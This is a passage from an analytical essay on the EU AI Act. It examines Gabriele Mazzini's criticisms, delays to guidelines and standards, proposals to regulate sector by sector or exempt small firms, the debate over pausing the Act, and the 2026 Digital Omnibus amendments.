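| Powers to adopt implementing acts | 12 | Set uniform conditions for applying it |
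| Guidelines | 9 | Explain how the Commission interprets it |
| Templates | 5 | Standardise documents that companies or authorities must produce |

These come to 38. Harmonised standards and codes of practice are also on Mazzini's list, without a number.

The total exaggerates how much companies are waiting for, because a power to adopt a delegated act is often just an option to update the law later. Article 97 lists the 12 powers, and four of them concern GPAI models. The Commission's draft had six such powers. Five of them are among the other eight in Article 97, including the power to add high-risk uses, and the sixth, over the definition of AI, was dropped. Outside the GPAI chapter, the number therefore rose from six to eight.

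The guidelines are better evidence for Mazzini's complaint. By August 2025 the Commission had issued 135 pages of guidelines on the bans, 13 on the definition of AI and 35 on GPAI models. A template for summarising training content added 13 pages, and the code of practice added more than 50. Together these documents contain nearly 250 pages of explanation for a law that takes up 144 pages in the Official Journal, and the guidelines on high-risk systems had not yet been issued.

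Those guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*, and were to include a comprehensive list of practical examples. The Commission missed the deadline and released part of a draft in May, the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), which deals with AI in products such as medical devices and machines. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* explains that a provider must describe its system's intended purpose consistently in all its materials. A disclaimer will not keep a system out of the high-risk category if customers will realistically use it in a high-risk way.

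The 2026 amendments removed some items from Mazzini's list and added others. The European Parliament and Council removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, two for approving codes of practice and one for a compulsory template on monitoring AI systems after they are sold. They gave the Commission new delegated powers, for instance to limit requirements that duplicate other product laws. They also asked for more guidance, with deadlines in August and September 2027.

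### What companies cannot know without standards

The most important unfinished items are the harmonised standards. Article 10 requires the data used to train a recruitment tool to be "sufficiently representative", and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither article specifies how many applicants from each group the data should include, how to measure accuracy, or what difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable. A standard can turn such phrases into tests and procedures.

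Without a standard, the provider must devise its own tests and hope that the authorities accept them. If it builds the system early, it may have to repeat tests and rewrite documentation when the standard arrives, but waiting means losing sales. Under Article 43(1), providers of biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise they need an outside body to do the assessment, and member states have been slow to designate such bodies.

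Mazzini told Spence that the requirements reflected the best thinking of the time but might not be specific enough for so many different applications, which would be hardest for smaller companies. The legislators have since accepted much of the point about standards. In the 2026 amendments, they acknowledged that delays in standards and national preparations had made compliance "heavier than expected", and they postponed the high-risk rules for that reason.

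The drafters share responsibility, because the 2021 proposal relied on the same standards. Its data rule was even stricter, requiring datasets to be complete and free of errors, which hardly any real dataset is. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". The Commission also underestimated compliance costs. According to Niestadt, its original impact assessment put the maximum for companies at €10,000, and the Commission later conceded that several of its estimates could prove too low.

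### What the draft already contained

The Commission's main reply to worries about the Act's breadth is that few AI systems face its main obligations. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question E-002203/2024(ASW)*, wrote on 21 January that the "vast majority" of systems do not face them. She added that the providers of many high-risk systems can carry out the assessment themselves.

Virkkunen's answer describes the law's design fairly, although it includes no figures. The high-risk rules are unlikely to affect a spam filter or a tool that recommends films. The answer is less useful to a company near the boundary, which must first establish whether those rules apply to it. When Virkkunen wrote, the guidelines meant to help with this were more than a year away. Self-assessment is also less helpful when nobody has published the standard to assess against.

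Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, thinks the Act has problems that Mazzini's account does not explain. Writing for Silicon Continent, he agrees that the rush after ChatGPT accounts for the confusion over GPAI models, but argues that the high-risk categories and the supervision system came earlier. An American entrepreneur told Garicano that he would stay out of Europe. The entrepreneur is building a tutoring tool that tailors lessons to what each child does not yet understand. The tool would be high-risk because it evaluates learning outcomes and directs learning, and adapting to students' frustrations would be illegal.

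Most of the rules in this example came from the Commission. Its 2021 list already included systems for assessing students, though later drafters added the wording about steering the learning process. Only the emotion ban was Parliament's idea. Both rules concern educational institutions, so they may not cover a version sold to parents for home use.

Garicano is only partly right about supervision. He counts the AI Office and the scientific panel as part of the system that predates ChatGPT, but the Council of the EU linked both to the GPAI rules agreed in December 2023. The board and the national authorities do come from the Commission's draft. The draft also required every national authority to employ people with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, fundamental rights and safety, a requirement Garicano singles out as unrealistic. The final Act added data protection and cybersecurity to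 that list.

Mazzini can therefore fairly blame Parliament and Council for the extra bans, most of the deployers' duties and the additional EU bodies. But the reliance on unwritten standards and most of the high-risk list come from the Commission's own 2021 draft. So does the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk and passed into the final Act almost unchanged. Parliament and Council later concluded that this definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. In 2026 they narrowed it to components intended to prevent or reduce dangers to health, safety or property, and excluded features that serve only convenience or performance.

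## What Mazzini proposes and how others answered

In November 2024, Mazzini wanted the EU to clarify the AI Act's rules. In spring 2025, they said they would have started with a few sectors and exempted small firms from some duties. By September 2025, they wanted the EU to undo the Act or change it substantially. The Commission and the standards bodies can clarify rules on their own, but the later proposals all need Parliament and the Council to legislate again.

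### Clarifying the rules

In the Aurora Live interview, Mazzini advised companies to suggest a reading to the regulator when a provision left room for interpretation. Small companies could do so through industry associations. He also wanted regulators to have their own technical experts, so that they could talk to companies without depending on the companies' views.

This is the least disruptive of the proposals, because companies would keep the legal framework they have been preparing for. But helping to write the standards takes time, and large firms have more of it to spare. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) report in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, that large enterprises have the most influence on the committees that write standards. About 35 standards are in preparation. A copy of one usually costs between €100 and €300,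 so the full set would cost about €3,500 to €10,500. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that standards of this kind must be free of charge, but two international standards bodies sued the Commission that December to protect their copyright.

### Starting with a few sectors

Mazzini told Spence they would now recommend "starting sector by sector", with very few, clearly defined high-risk uses. The EU would build up supervision gradually and test ideas as it went.

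This reverses the horizontal design of the 2021 draft. While Mazzini was still at the Commission, he and the researcher Filippo Bagni wrote in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector* (2023) that the Commission had weighed the options and found a horizontal law the most appropriate. However, the draft's aim of a single market did not require a horizontal law, since the EU's medical device rules cover only one sector and apply in every member state.

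Mazzini's August 2025 slides list the original aims for the Act. Several fit with starting with rules for particular sectors, including a limited number of regulated uses, building on existing law and the motto "less is more". Another, a focus on "the overall framework & governance", sounds more like a horizontal law. Mazzini wrote the list four years after the draft, so it may partly reflect hindsight.

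Banking illustrates how a sectoral approach could reduce duplicated compliance work. Mazzini and Bagni explain that the 2021 draft classed credit scoring as high-risk but let banks rely on their existing procedures. A bank that met the governance rules in banking law also satisfied the Act's duty to have a quality management system. It could meet other duties, such as risk management and record-keeping, as part of the procedures banking law already required. A sectoral approach would go further by adding the few missing rules to banking law itself. N26, a German online bank, told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's conformity assessment and Germany's risk-management rules for banks overlapped by about 90%.

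Hacker and colleagues recommend something similar. They would take credit scoring and insurance off the high-risk list and move employment into a separate directive, which would oblige the EU to consult unions and employers first. For products such as machines and medical devices, they would leave AI to the existing product laws if legislators updated those laws by a fixed date, such as 2 August 2028. Any sector whose laws were not updated by then would fall back under the AI Act.

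The car industry already has an arrangement like this, with mixed results. The Act leaves AI in vehicles to vehicle-approval law, which legislators have to adapt separately. BMW told the researchers that it did not know when or how legislators would do so. Moving more sectors out of the Act would cut duplicate paperwork but could also spread this uncertainty. People would have less protection in any sector whose own rules took years to arrive.

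### Exempting small firms

Mazzini also regretted that the Act has no rule of the form "if your turnover is below X, you're exempt from Y". The Act does offer small firms lower assessment fees, simpler documentation and access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test their systems under an authority's supervision. Mazzini wondered whether authorities would have the capacity to make sandboxes useful, and whether companies would accept the delay.

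The 2021 draft contained a small exemption of this kind. A credit-scoring system did not count as high-risk if a small provider built it for its own use. Parliament removed the exemption in its 2023 position after some stakeholders invoked the principle of "same activity, same risks, same rules", and the final Act does not include it.

Mazzini accepts that small companies can build harmful systems. A start-up with 15 employees might sell recruitment software to employers who screen hundreds of thousands of applicants, so its turnover is a poor measure of how many people a biased tool could harm. Hacker and colleagues advise against a blanket exemption for this reason. They would keep the same requirements for everyone and help small firms meet them through free advice sessions, ready-made documents and vouchers for assessments.

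The effect of an exemption depends on what "Y" is. Exempting a small firm from a fee or a form would do the public little harm, but exempting it from bias testing would defeat the purpose of the rule. Mazzini did not tell Spence which duties they would drop.

### Do the costs favour large firms?

The case for exemptions rests on the claim that the Act favours large companies. Mazzini told EY that big technology firms have the lawyers, policy advisers and technical expertise to comply, and that start-ups and other small firms do not. Part of the cost of complying is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's turnover. If, for example, legal advice and documentation for one product cost €100,000, that would be 10% of annual turnover for a company that earns €1 million and 0.01% for one that earns €1 billion.

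Hacker and colleagues collected evidence on this in September and October 2025 through 15 interviews, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. They deliberately chose companies of different sizes as well as civil society organisations. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks.

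Most participants supported the Act's aims, but companies described a heavier burden on small firms. One founder said a start-up in a high-risk field has to hire a regulatory officer on its first day, alongside its chief technology officer. Some companies were avoiding high-risk products altogether. Others reported that customers preferred large, established suppliers, assuming they were more likely to comply.

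The interviews record perceptions, some of them unreliable. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment company, called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies and said the Act was about a thousand pages long, when it is 144. She also said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" for Empion, which had begun preparing early. The researchers did not measure costs, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The interviews support Mazzini on the direction of the effect but do not show its size.

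Mazzini fears that the Act might hold back European AI as a whole, and told Spence that the possibility of companies leaving the EU had come up only in passing while the Act was being developed. *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), published by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, argues that regulation explains little of Europe's weakness, and puts more weight on finance, energy prices and Europe's long focus on industries such as cars. Europe's share of global spending on high-tech research fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, before the GDPR or the AI Act existed. Between 2013 and 2024, private investment in AI came to $471 billion in the United States and around $50 billion in the EU. Bruegel adds that China has strict rules for AI and is close behind the United States.

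The gap predates the AI Act, so the Act did not create it, but the Act could still widen it. China is an imperfect comparison, because many of the rules Bruegel mentions concern censorship and data flows, not product testing. Figures for whole economies also don't address Mazzini's point about small firms, which Bruegel concedes regulation can burden disproportionately.

### Stopping the law

In the September 2025 interview, which Silicon Continent quotes in English, Mazzini's advice was to "stop it and undo what already applies—or change it substantially". Mazzini now doubted "whether AI technology should be regulated at all" and thought it would have been better to close specific legal gaps. A few months earlier, they had told Spence that they still believed in the value of regulating AI.

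The two positions may be closer than they sound. Mazzini had long objected to regulating AI as a technology, and closing legal gaps is also regulation. Mazzini may have given up on a single AI law but still seen a need for some rules on how people use AI.

Only the Commission can propose repealing the Act. By September 2025 the first bans and the duties for general-purpose AI already applied, so a full repeal would have removed the ban on social scoring along with the rules Mazzini dislikes. EU law on data protection, product safety and liability would have stayed in place, and legislators could have added whatever was missing.

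The list of gaps might be short for medical devices. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a German medical software company, told Hacker and colleagues that human oversight was the only really new element in the Act. The list would be much longer for recruitment or education software, because the EU's product safety laws had not previously covered it. Until the EU filled those gaps, member states could pass their own AI laws, and companies could face the national differences that Mazzini's draft was supposed to prevent. Firms that had prepared early would also lose part of what they had spent.

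### Replies to Mazzini

Few people have answered Mazzini directly. In September 2024, Androuët asked the Commission whether it shared his "fears and regrets", noting that the EU and the UK together produced only 2% of AI patents between 2010 and 2022, against 61% for China. Those patents all predate the Act, so they are not evidence of its effects. The Commission may have replied, but the closest traceable answer was not a response to Mazzini. In January 2025, Virkkunen defended the Act's limited reach in an answer to a different member, Piotr Müller, about burdens on small firms.

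Erixon, who works at the economic think tank ECIPE, responded to the September 2025 interview. He agreed that the law needed replacing or improving, but thought Mazzini blamed the GPAI rules too much. He also faulted the Act's basic legal concepts and its attempt to protect rights through a law about one technology.

Erixon sees two reasonable arguments for a pause. It would give regulators time to explain the rules, and it might signal to investors that Europe is a good place to develop AI. But he thinks one or two years would be too short for either, and that a delay alone improves nothing. He wants the EU to review all the laws that affect AI and data, including the GDPR, the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. He suspects that changing the AI Act alone would have little economic effect. If he is right, repealing it would help European companies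 less than Mazzini hopes.

### The dispute over a pause

Others debated the timetable without referring to Mazzini. On 16 September 2025, four days after the interview appeared, Mario Draghi called the Act a "source of uncertainty", according to *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* (Nugent, 2025). Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report on Europe's competitiveness for the EU, wanted to suspend the coming rules on high-risk systems until their drawbacks were clearer. His request was narrower than Mazzini's because the bans and the GPAI duties would have stayed in force.

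Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, replied to Draghi in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review. Schrepel argues that a pause only postpones rigid rules, and proposes adjusting the law based on its results. Companies would report machine-readable data, which authorities would use to track the Act's effects. If the number of incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set level, the EU would have to revise the law.

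This would address Mazzini's complaint that the Act is hard to update, and it would replace guesses about the burden on small firms with figures, though those firms would have more to report. A trigger can force legislators to reopen the law, but they would still have to agree on a new version, which is the slowest part of the process.

The Commission rejected a moratorium in September 2025, and several civil society groups also defended the timetable. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that understaffed authorities would enforce the rules gently at first anyway, but that a formal moratorium would stop them from pursuing even deliberate and serious violations. Michael Kolain, of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, accused large technology companies of causing delays and then using them to argue for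 a postponement. He was open to two years of lenient enforcement for small and medium-sized firms, which would meet part of Mazzini's concern without removing any duties.

Hacker and colleagues themselves favoured a delay, because companies could not follow standards that did not yet exist. One of their options was to apply the high-risk rules from August 2027 and enforce them a year later.

### What the EU changed in 2026

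On 19 November 2025, two months after rejecting a moratorium, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament adopted it in June. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission traces the proposal to a wider programme to lighten regulation. There is no evidence that Mazzini influenced the amendments, and Mazzini does not appear to have commented on them publicly.

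| Mazzini's proposal | Closest change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clarify the rules quickly | More guidance, with deadlines in August and September 2027 |
| Start sector by sector | The horizontal law stays, but the Commission can limit requirements that duplicate other product laws |
| Regulate few, clearly defined high-risk uses | A narrower definition of "safety component" for AI in products |
| Exempt small firms by size | Extra relief for smaller firms, but no general exemption |
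| Stop the law and undo what applies | A delay for the high-risk rules; the existing bans stay and two more join them |

The European Parliament and Council moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Providers will still face much the same requirements. The law firm Kennedys observed in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the Commission's proposal changed the timing of the core requirements but not their content.

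Industrial companies gained extra time, and the narrower definition of a safety component and the Commission's new power to limit duplicate requirements could both reduce their duties. That power is also a modest step towards sectoral regulation. *Digital Omnibus AI Act* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason, also lists relief for small firms and for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. It describes the Act's structure and risk-based logic as unchanged.

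The deal satisfied neither side of the wider dispute. In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights network EDRi urged lawmakers to reject it and asked for guidance, resources and strong enforcement instead. Apart from the enforcement, these requests resemble what Mazzini had wanted in November 2024. In a later analysis, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi objected that the EU was weakening safeguards before they had applied. Raposo, who considers the Act excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" on Verfassungsblog.

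The amendments did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, Mazzini's main target in September 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect as planned.
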